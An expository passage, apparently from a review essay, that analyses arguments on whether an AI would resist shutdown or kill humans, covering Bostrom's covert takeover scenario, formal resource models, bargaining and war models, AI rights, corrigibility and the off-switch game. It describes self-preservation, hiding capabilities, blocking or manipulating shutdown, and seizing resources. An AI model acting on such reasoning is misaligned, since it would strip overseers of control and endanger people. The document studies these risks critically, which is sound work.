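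Bostrom acknowledged that expansion might not be worthwhile for an agent that lacked cheap technology or had to compete with others of similar power. He also wrote that nobody yet fully understood the strategic considerations that arise when a superintelligence suspects that others exist.

Bostrom gave both reasons in his conclusion. He argued that an AI that calculates pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. He added in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

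The footnote gives more weight to resources, but this is a weak claim, because everything with mass is a physical resource in this sense, including the rocks on Pluto. An AI would still have to find a particular resource worth taking. The word "might" is right for threats, since people endanger an AI at some stages of its growth and not at others. Bostrom then says that the AI's behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating. He does not say whether the extra decimals would come from greater safety or from more computers.

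### From one opponent to the species

Bostrom wrote about the threat at more length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where one chapter describes how an AI might take over the world. Researchers build an AI that can improve itself, and it becomes better at this than they are. It then hides its abilities and plans while it prepares, until it is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom suggests that the open phase might begin with a strike that eliminates humanity and any automatic systems humans have built that could intelligently oppose the AI. As an example of a weapon, he imagines tiny devices that copy themselves and spread around the world in concentrations too low to notice. At a chosen moment they would all start producing nerve gas or mosquito-sized robots that hunt for targets.

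The strike addresses the main difficulty in Omohundro's story, which is that other people react when a robot kills someone. Bostrom's AI simultaneously kills everyone who could react. The prospect of retaliation would deter an AI from killing one person, but it gives this AI a reason to kill everyone. The AI also attacks automatic systems, which shows that it is removing opposition, whether living or not.

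However, most people could not seriously threaten such an AI, and a hermit is less of a threat to it than an automated missile battery. The hermit dies anyway because the weapon covers the whole planet and sparing him would take extra effort. The scenario has the AI kill everyone partly because it assumes a weapon that can kill everyone as easily as a few. It also assumes that the AI can manage without human workers. Bostrom offered the scenario as one possibility, and mentioned others in which an AI gains power by manipulating politics or financial markets. He did not compare the strike with disarming people and leaving them alive.

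He then described an alternative in which the AI is sure that humans cannot interfere. It might not target them at all, and they would die because it covered the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing centres. So in Bostrom's account, the AI has a motive to strike only if it has some doubt about its own safety. Two chapters later, when he asked whether doom is the default outcome, he based his general argument for extinction on resources, pointing out that humans consist of "conveniently located atoms" and depend on many more resources nearby.

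### A formal model of the resource argument

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to put the argument into mathematics. Benson-Tilsen was at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked with Soares at MIRI. They were answering several critics, including Frank Tipler, who had written that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

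Their model divides the universe into regions. Each region *i* is in some state *sᵢ*, and the agent gives a value *Uᵢ* to every state that the region could be in. The agent's score is the sum of these values when it finishes:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and an action may use up resources or produce more. The agent follows a plan with the highest final score among those it can carry out.

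An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives the same value to every state of that region. It might seem that such an agent would have no reason to do anything there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show why it would. They call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and pays back whatever it borrowed, as solar panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. They then prove three theorems:

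1. If a region to which the agent is indifferent offers a cheap lunch, and some best plan leaves enough resources spare to start it, then at least one best plan takes resources from that region.
2. If the resources from that region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes them.
3. The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that any change in the region could cost it.

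Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world they call the Bit Universe. A tiny version of it has two regions of three cells each, and each cell holds 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a cell that holds 0 or 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. The agent starts with no energy and scores one point for every 1 in its own region, which starts as 0 0 0. People live in the other region, which starts as 1 0 1, and they survive only as long as that exact pattern does.

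If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn one of its own cells to get the energy to improve another, and it ends with 1 point. If it burns the people's three cells, it gets enough energy to turn all of its own cells into 1s, and it scores 3. It will therefore destroy the people's region, although it has no preference about what happens there. The outcome changes if the agent values something in that region:

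| What the agent values in the people's region | Best score if it leaves the region alone | Best score if it interferes | How the region ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | X X X |
| Each 1, at two points | 5 | 7 | 1 1 1 |
| The exact pattern 1 0 1, at one point | 2 | 3 | X X X |
| The exact pattern 1 0 1, at three points | 4 | 3 | 1 0 1 |

The agent that values 1s in the people's region kills them by "improving" the region instead of burning it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw this lesson from their own version of the example, in which the agent values only 1s. They think human preferences are too complicated for an agent with unrelated goals to satisfy by accident. Their general model also allows an agent to value an exact pattern, as in the last two rows. In those rows, people survive only if the agent values keeping them as they are at more than two points, which is what it would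 gain by burning their region.

The size of that gain therefore matters. To show that the real Earth is worth stripping, Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning all of that living matter would therefore yield only as much energy as the land receives from the sun in ten days, so an AI would have much more reason to take the land for its sunlight than for the people and plants on it.

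Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that abundant resources elsewhere are not enough to protect people. A critic who claims that an AI would leave the Earth alone has to show that stripping it would take more resources than it yields. This conclusion follows partly from how they built their model. The agent acts in every region at every step, so work on the Earth never delays work in the asteroid belt. It also searches all possible plans for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems could not do this and that their model does not show when a more limited agent would start to behave this way. They also say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult. The theorems make the argument's assumptions explicit, but they are not evidence that anyone will build an agent that meets them.

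The people in the model cannot threaten the agent, because they make no plans and the agent is outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that they could represent self-preservation only crudely, for instance with a rule that the agent loses all effective actions if certain regions enter certain states. Under such a rule, the agent would try to keep those regions out of the fatal states using as few resources as possible. Whether that meant killing the inhabitants or locking a door would depend on which states the modeller had chosen as fatal. The model therefore supports the resource argument but does not take the interference argument further than Omohundro and Bostrom had.

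### What the public heard

Bostrom reversed the order of the arguments in his footnote when he spoke to the press. In August 2014 he told Kathleen Miles of *The Huffington Post* that an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips would soon realise that it would be better off without humans, because they might decide to switch it off, and then there would be fewer paper clips. He then mentioned that human bodies contain a lot of atoms that could become paper clips. A threat is easier to grasp in conversation than a claim about using matter efficiently.

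Tim Urban, who writes the illustrated blog *Wait But Why*, gave both reasons in the same order in January 2015. In his story, a small company builds an AI called Turry that practises writing a friendly note to customers in convincing handwriting. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour, and a month later people all over the world begin to choke. Humanity is extinct by the end of the day. Urban explains that humans could have destroyed Turry or changed its code, and that changing its code would have been just as bad for its goal, which is Bostrom's point about goal-content integrity. He adds that people were also a convenient source of atoms. This is one of the clearest popular statements of the interference argument, but Urban calls killing everyone the logical thing to do without weighing it against milder precautions.

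In Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which loosely adapts Bostrom's book, an AI kills everyone because that is the fastest way to complete its task, not because people are a threat or a resource. Its programmers tell it to cure cancer as quickly and reliably as possible, and it launches the world's nuclear missiles, because cancer disappears when there are no people left to have it.

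Alexander deals with power and shutdown in a separate example. An AI that has a year to calculate as many digits of pi as possible expects to produce one trillion. If it spent a month seizing a supercomputer two hundred times as fast, it could produce nearly two hundred trillion, so the attempt is worthwhile despite a small chance of failure. It would do even better by taking control of human civilisation and directing people to build more computers, a plan that needs them alive. Alexander says that this AI would work hard to stop anyone from turning it off and would regard any attempt as hostile, but he does not say that it would kill anyone to avoid being turned off. The FAQ explains why an AI would resist shutdown and how an AI might kill everyone, but it does not connect the two.

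## When would an AI fight rather than bargain?

Omohundro's chess robot has two ways to stay switched on, guarding its plug or killing the roboticist. It never considers making a deal with her. If she offered to let it play every evening if it did her chores during the day, it would have to weigh those games against what it could expect from a fight it might lose.

Carl Shulman, then at the organisation that became MIRI, compared an AI's reasons to fight humanity with its reasons to bargain in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). That year he, Yudkowsky and colleagues also warned that AIs might take the resources people need to live. In his own paper, Shulman considered an AI that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win a conflict than one sure of victory, and he argued that it also has less reason to start one.

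Others had already suggested limits of this kind. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that an AI living among people who could hurt it would benefit from staying on good terms with them. A talk summary on Omohundro's own site (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) suggested that weaker beings might coexist with stronger ones because posing a hard problem seems to be easier than solving one. Shulman added an account of what an AI would have to compare before it attacked.

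### The attack-or-cooperate rule

In symbols, the AI attacks if

p × W + (1 − p) × L > C

Here *p* is the AI's chance of winning, *W* is the value it puts on winning, *L* is the value of trying and failing, and *C* is the value of cooperating. Solving for *p* shows that the AI attacks only if *p* is greater than (C − L) / (W − L).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI gets all the world's resources if it wins, which it values at 1, and nothing if it fails, which it values at 0. Humans offer it 1 per cent of all resources if it keeps the peace. Whether it accepts depends on how much it wants the other 99 per cent.

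| What the AI wants | Value of a 1% share | Chance of winning above which it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, each worth as much as the last | 0.01 | 1% |
| One museum in perfect repair, which a 1% share almost pays for | 0.95 | 95% |

The AI that wants paperclips would fight even at very poor odds, while the AI that looks after the museum would need to be almost certain of winning. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips would also need to be almost certain, because it would use the resources to check its count again, which is worth very little to it. It would still take everything if it could do so at no risk.

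The result also depends on what the AI gets by cooperating. If the museum's owners plan to delete it on Monday whether or not it cooperates, *C* (cooperating) is no better than *L* (losing), and any chance of winning makes fighting the better choice. The interference argument assumes that cooperating AIs are in a similar position.

In case nobody could build reliably safe AIs, Shulman suggested building systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, and committing credibly to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it gets by winning a fight.

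The two suggestions work best together. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If it wants paperclips, humans would have to offer it 30 per cent of everything to make peace as attractive as war. If it wants to look after the museum, 1 per cent would be more than enough. But giving an AI modest wants means choosing its goals, so doing this helps only if modest wants are easier to instil than good ones.

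### What the risk of shutdown does to the comparison

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculated how the risk of shutdown affects whether an AI confronts humans. In his model, an AI earns a fixed reward at every step while it runs, and at each step there is a fixed probability that humans will shut it down permanently. The AI can accept this risk or "confront" the humans, which removes the risk permanently but carries a one-time penalty.

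The AI also has a discount factor, written γ, which measures how much it cares about the future. If γ is 0.99, a reward one step away is worth 99 per cent as much as a reward now. With a reward of 1 per step and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, the two choices are worth:

- cooperating: 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50
- confronting: 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99, minus the cost of the confrontation

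The AI therefore confronts people unless doing so would lose it about 49 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov assumes that a confrontation always succeeds, but without that assumption his formulas can be used to calculate how likely success must be for the AI to choose confrontation. The table below is based on the same 1 per cent chance of shutdown, no loss of reward from confrontation itself, and a value of zero for failure.

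| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of a successful confrontation | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 999 | 9% |

An AI that cares mostly about the next few steps has no reason to fight, because a small risk of shutdown matters little to it, but an AI with very long plans would fight even if it were likely to lose. Step 1 of the interference argument therefore has to describe a goal that extends far into the future.

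Saklakov also argues that if an AI would lose nothing by confronting humans, rational humans will see this and shut it down first, so peace cannot last. He concludes that peace requires the AI to be worse off if it fights, either because its goals penalise harm to people or because people have constrained it enough. However, he assumes that humans cannot offer the AI anything or promise to leave it running. He also counts disabling the off switch as "confrontation", so his result concerns when an AI would resist control, not when it would kill.

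### Why the two sides might fail to agree

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that they happen at all. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon used a bargaining model to explain why they do. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025).

In the model, two sides want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war leaves. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. Such a split exists as long as war destroys something and the two sides agree on the odds.

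The AI and the humans may disagree about their odds of winning a war. If each side believes it has an 80 per cent chance, each expects 0.64 from fighting, and no split can give both that much.

Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. Multiple-choice test scores are weak evidence of who would win, and there has been no earlier war between the two to learn from. Weapons that work on people, such as germs, may do nothing to machines. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile and see no need to bargain with them. He acknowledges that the difficulty of predicting the winner is not enough on its own to cause a war, because both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds.

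Bargaining is also harder if the AI is hiding its strength, as the AI in Bostrom's scenario does while it prepares. An AI could get a better offer by showing what it can do, but this might convince its builders to switch it off. If it keeps its strength hidden, they will offer it too little.

Hidden information can make an attack less likely. An AI that does not know whether people have a secret way of disabling it may think it has a lower chance of winning, and so decide not to attack. If it attacks anyway, the same uncertainty gives it a reason to kill everyone who might have such a method.

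### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can agree about their odds of winning and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Goldstein expects this to happen because AIs are likely to keep getting stronger, so an AI that accepts a small share today may be able to demand a much larger one later.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows how this can cause a war. Each year there is a pot worth 1. A war this year would destroy a fifth of each pot and give the rest to the winner. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning this year, but only 10 per cent next year.

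If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they keep the peace and the AI lets them have this year's whole pot, they get 1 this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war, so it would not settle for less, and humans would get at most 0.28. Their total would be at most 1.28, so they do better by attacking now.

The AI would promise to take less next year, because a war this year is worth only 0.16 to it. But nothing could make it keep the promise once it was stronger. Goldstein compares this with 1981, when Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful.

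In this example the humans attack, presumably by shutting the AI down. Goldstein adds that the AI may foresee this and strike first. However, in the numbers above the AI has the same 10 per cent chance of winning whoever starts the war, so it gains nothing by starting one. Striking first makes sense for a growing AI only if surprise gives it some advantage.

An AI may do better by waiting than by attacking now. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 90 per cent chance in a year if people leave it running. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they will shut it down in the meantime, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent chance of winning. It attacks now only if it thinks the chance of shutdown is above two thirds. So the threat of shutdown can make an AI attack earlier and at worse odds, but without that threat it may still attack later.

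The off switch is particularly hard to bargain over because, as Goldstein points out, an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation. In an ordinary dispute about money, the two sides can split the difference without either becoming much stronger. Goldstein compares the off switch to the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that would give a decisive advantage to whichever side held it. A dispute over whether an AI may improve itself is hard to settle for the same reason, since allowing a little improvement gives the AI a little more power.

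### Why a war might become a massacre

None of this explains why an AI would kill everyone instead of fighting until it got better terms. One explanation, from Goldstein, is that the usual limits on war might be missing.

He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, which is an option people choose because each expects the others to notice it too. In war, each side can stop at a coastline, or use only conventional weapons, because it expects the other to do the same. Two armies might both prefer a limited war to a total one, but each will fight a total war if it expects the other to.

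Many such limits depend on both sides having something similar to lose. Armies may spare each other's cities partly because they have cities of their own, but AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, and biological weapons might threaten only humans. The AIs' data centres may also be in human cities, so that people could not attack them without killing people who live nearby.

Goldstein therefore suggests making AIs and humans more alike in what they can lose. For example, designers could separate civilian AIs from military ones, or governments could give AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish a "price list" for acts of war, which might match each human city with a particular computer cluster.

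Unlike in the interference argument, many people might die because neither side knows how to stop the war, and human attacks on data centres might cause some of the deaths. An AI that wanted only a better bargain could end up in such a war.

### Would legal rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law makes a fight more likely. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. He and Goldstein circulated a draft in 2024, and the *Virginia Law Review* published the final version in June 2026.

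They begin by noting that a company may delete or retrain an AI it owns whenever it likes. It has good reason to, because a replacement that shares 80 per cent of the company's goals is worth much more to it than an AI that shares 40 per cent. If the AI resisted, the police and the courts would side with the company. The company benefits from shutting the AI down, but if the AI fights back, everyone is at risk, because it may regard anyone who would help the company as an enemy.

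As in the strike Bostrom imagined, the AI has a reason not to stop at one opponent, because it could face reprisals. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides have reason to attack decisively or not at all. They present the choice in a payoff table where only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
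| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

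Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, had also applied the prisoner's dilemma to this question. He wrote that earlier writers, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, had neglected the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat and try to eliminate them. That is too strong, since Omohundro described a robot that kills to protect itself and Bostrom imagined an AI striking humanity, but they did devote more space to other dangers.

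Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace might be easier to reach in a game with different payoffs. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. They also count anything that might stop humans from pursuing their goals as an "attack". An AI that confiscated every advanced chip but left people alive could qualify, so the table does not show that killing is the best form of attack.

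They then look for ways to avoid a fight. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects deletion. A treaty not to attack fails because no one would be left to bring a lawsuit after a breach. A legal right not to be shut down looks more promising. In their example, it raises what the AI gets by obeying humans who exploit it from 0 to 1,500 and lowers what the humans get from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and humans still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000.

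But a small change in the numbers breaks this arrangement. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, an AI that needs more than 1,000 to keep the peace leaves humans with less than 2,999. Humans would then do better to leave the AI alone, and an AI left alone does better by attacking. Humans could also repeal the right, particularly if they worried about the AI becoming stronger.

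Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. Corporations already have such rights, as do nation-states, according to their summary for the Institute for Law & AI. A company might give an AI computing time in return for a cure for a cancer. Both sides gain from a bargain of that size, and a court can enforce it. If they expect many more such bargains, each has a reason not to destroy the other. *Beyond Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes up their argument and claims that a strategy based only on controlling AIs may be dangerously unstable.

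In Shulman's terms, trade raises the value of cooperating, but it prevents an attack only if it raises the value of winning by less. An AI that still needs human workers would lose the benefits of trade if it killed them, while one with robots that can do the same work could win the war and then produce the goods itself.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people might remain useful even to an AI that is better than them at everything. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 in an hour by designing medicines, or $20 by cleaning a laboratory. It gains by paying a person $10 to clean. Economists call this comparative advantage. But the example only compares hiring the person with the AI doing the cleaning itself, not with taking the land and energy that keep her alive or building a robot to replace her.

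### When the AI is strong enough to take everything

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. They think a weak AI is easy to control, while a sufficiently strong one may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. Goldstein says that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less in a war as the gap in power widens.

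In the bargaining model, superior strength reduces people's share to roughly what the AI would expect to lose by fighting, but does not by itself rule out a deal. Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources at stake. Fighting is then worth 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent of those resources, to the AI. It would still prefer a peace that gave it 98.5 per cent and left people 1.5 per cent. People's share shrinks towards nothing as the AI's victory becomes more certain and war less destructive. Even a generous agreement would be worth little if the AI could safely break it the next day.

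*The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, a post on the EA Forum, acknowledges the common view among social scientists that war is usually costly and compromise is better. It argues that an agent would still plausibly try to take control, often with results as bad as extinction, if it was powerful enough, acted as a single unit and cared nothing for others. The post says the outcome is hard to predict if the agent lacks unity or cares a little about others. A group of AIs that cannot trust one another may find a war with humanity costly even if they are strong enough together to win it.

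The case for bargaining therefore depends on how long AIs remain strong enough to be worth bargaining with but weak enough to fear a war. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs of moderate power to predominate in the short and medium term, and think that some superintelligent systems might still gain from trade. But humans and AIs can both see that the balance of power may change, which gives humans a reason to act early. As a remedy, Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AIs from improving other AIs.

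## What became of the shutdown version of the argument?

Goldstein treats the off switch as something an AI and its makers would fight over. Other researchers had already asked whether engineers could prevent that conflict by building an AI that does not mind being switched off. The shutdown version of the interference argument fails at step 2 for such an AI, because a person who can switch it off does not threaten anything it wants.

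In *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), Stuart Armstrong, who later examined Omohundro's predictions, imagined someone sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. Armstrong pointed out that the AI would then have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or "the human who will press the button", which would hardly slow down a very intelligent machine. The AI could stop the person from pressing the button without killing them. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the button.

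### An AI that accepts correction

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a longer treatment in October of that year, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, presented it at a workshop in Texas the following January. Armstrong and Yudkowsky were among them. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, although a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. A corrigible AI has to do at least four things:

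1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers.
3. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It makes sure that any new agents it builds, and any later versions of itself, are corrigible too.

They rejected penalizing the AI for bad behaviour as a solution. An AI penalized for deception would still have reason to look for ways to mislead people that the programmers' definition of deception didn't cover, much as Omohundro's robot robbed people just outside the forbidden distance from a cash machine. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

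They also doubted that making an AI uncertain about its goal would help. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require, and plan to complain if it does anything alarming. The AI would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

Soares and his colleagues then studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that tells the AI to shut down. The AI gets points for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing how many points shutdown should earn. In the invented example below, normal work is worth 100 points and there is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button. The AI can give up 1 point either to block the button for certain or to provoke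 them into pressing it.

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 99 | 49 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 150 | 105 | 99 | 149 |

An AI that receives too little reward for being shut down will block the shutdown button, and one that receives too much will get itself shut down, perhaps by frightening the programmers. It has no reason to interfere with their decision only if the reward is close to the value of its normal work. That value keeps changing, for example when the AI wins a lottery and so has more to lose from being switched off.

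Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adjusts the payment as the AI goes along. If *U_N* scores normal work and *U_S* scores shutting down, then an AI that has taken action *a* receives *U_S* plus a correction when someone presses the button:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The AI now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the odds of a press. Soares and colleagues proved that it also shuts down when told to, but they found two serious faults in this design.

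First, the AI has no reason to keep the button working. If it writes software for a fleet of construction machines, it will not spend any time making them obey the shutdown command, because the correction offsets any loss to the AI from what the machines do after the button is pressed.

Second, the AI behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads it to "manage the news". In the paper's example, the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the correction gives the AI 10 points even when it lands tails. An AI that could not reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button.

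Soares and his colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open. They wanted to remove the motive for resisting shutdown, and the resistance they described was deceiving people, blocking the button and building machines without a button. They did not say that an AI would kill to keep running. The second fault even gives an AI a reason to threaten people that is unrelated to its survival.

Goldstein and Pamela Robinson accept that danger in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which proposes building AIs whose final goal is to be shut down. An AI that escaped its makers' control and reached its own off-button would press it, ending the escape and alerting everyone to what the AI could do. An AI that could not reach the button might instead manipulate people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious, but their argument depends on the AI finding it easier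 to reach the button than to threaten the people who guard it.

### A robot that asks first

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley were more hopeful about uncertainty. In *The Off-Switch Game*, they give a robot the goal of doing what a particular person wants, without telling it exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or turn it off.

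Russell later illustrated the game with a hotel booking, an example that *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through. Rob, a robot assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely.

- If he books at once, the expected value is 10.
- If he asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and in that case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

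So Rob does better by asking. If Alice refuses, he learns that the hotel was a bad idea, so her refusal doesn't obstruct his goal. The Berkeley team proved that if the person always decides correctly, a robot of this kind never loses by waiting, and it gains if it is unsure whether its plan is good or bad for her. A robot that treats being switched off as a random event, unrelated to her interests, sees no advantage in waiting.

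People do make mistakes, however, and a confident robot has less to gain from asking them. The Berkeley team's own example is a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. Neth shows that even a low error rate can make asking the worse choice. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. But Alice's answer may misrepresent what she wants, because Rob mishears her or she is fooling herself. If that happens more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, he does better to book without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

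Designers could make Rob less sure of himself, but the Berkeley team found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also acknowledged that, in the game, the robot can learn what Alice wants only through the button. If it had another way to learn this, it might disable the button, find out, and then decide for itself.

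Neth adds that some agents would not want the information. The proof assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free evidence, since it might mislead them. An agent that suspects its own updating may go wrong can also rationally refuse it, and a well-informed machine probably should have that suspicion.

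None of these failures leads Rob to kill anyone. When he overrules Alice, it is because he expects her to like the hotel, and her death would be a disaster by his own standards. The off-switch game therefore strengthens the case against step 5 as well as step 2. But it assumes that engineers can make an AI care about what people want, while the interference argument is about an AI whose makers tried to do this and failed. The AI that drugs people is uncertain about many things, but it is certain that satisfaction is what counts.

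### Russell, LeCun and the coffee

Russell gave the argument its best-known illustration, a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The Berkeley team credit the line to his 2016 article in *Scientific American*. Russell (2017) told a conference that a robot with an objective has an incentive to disable its off switch. He told *Vanity Fair* that the coffee robot would kill anyone who threatened it on the way, because it would have to counter every risk to getting the coffee.

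He was replying to LeCun, who had also told the BBC that robots would have no survival instinct, because nobody would build one in. In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador repeated the point in *Scientific American*, writing that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination any more than horns do. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Russell replied. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, joined in and tried to identify where the two sides disagreed. LessWrong preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

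Russell described a toy problem in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A "human" has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best plan always includes pressing this button, even though the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

If the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robot, the robot expects 0.99 points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button. Russell is right about this, which answers the claim that someone would have to build in a survival instinct. But the coffee robot, like Omohundro's chess robot, attacks because its goal gives no value to the human's life. Russell's problem also assumes that nobody retaliates and the button never fails. If the robot lost 0.02 points for pressing the button,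 it would expect only 0.98 points from pressing it and would leave the human alone.

LeCun replied that engineers would include such a penalty. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent not to have a way of adding more safeguards later. He also said that the robot would have no reason to survive once the coffee arrives. This is correct for a task that finishes, but step 1 requires a goal that lasts.

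Russell replied that a capable company had already put the wrong objective into a powerful system. Facebook, LeCun's employer, had chosen what to show billions of people by maximising clicks, then stopped using that measure because it did harm. LeCun thought this unremarkable, since the company had noticed the problem and corrected it. By the end of the exchange, he was proposing that everyone could agree that designers can't foresee every consequence of an objective and must be able to update it. He thought the real disagreement was over the risk of building a dangerously powerful system whose objective nobody could modify. This is the problem of corrigibility, and LeCun didn't explain why a machine pursuing its old objective would let anyone change it.

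Zador made a different objection, which weakens the claim about killing more. He argued that if the robot is not all-powerful, killing people is very risky, because the survivors will retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If it is all-powerful, it has many other ways to stay safe, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its switch. Zador concluded that killing everyone would almost never be the best plan. The point about retaliation is an objection to step 3, and the point about other ways to stay safe is an objection to step 4.

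Russell did not show that killing everyone would be the best plan in a realistic situation. He said he had only described the solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. That is a good reason to worry about losing control of AI, but Zador's force field would leave the people outside it alive. Zador's "almost never" also goes too far, since an AI strong enough to win a war but not to build the force field would fall between his two cases.

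Bengio thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of giving AIs the right values, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. Alex Turner, who studies when AIs seek power, criticised the exchange in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* (TurnTrout). He wrote that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a trained AI learns to seek power.

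### An agent that guards its reward

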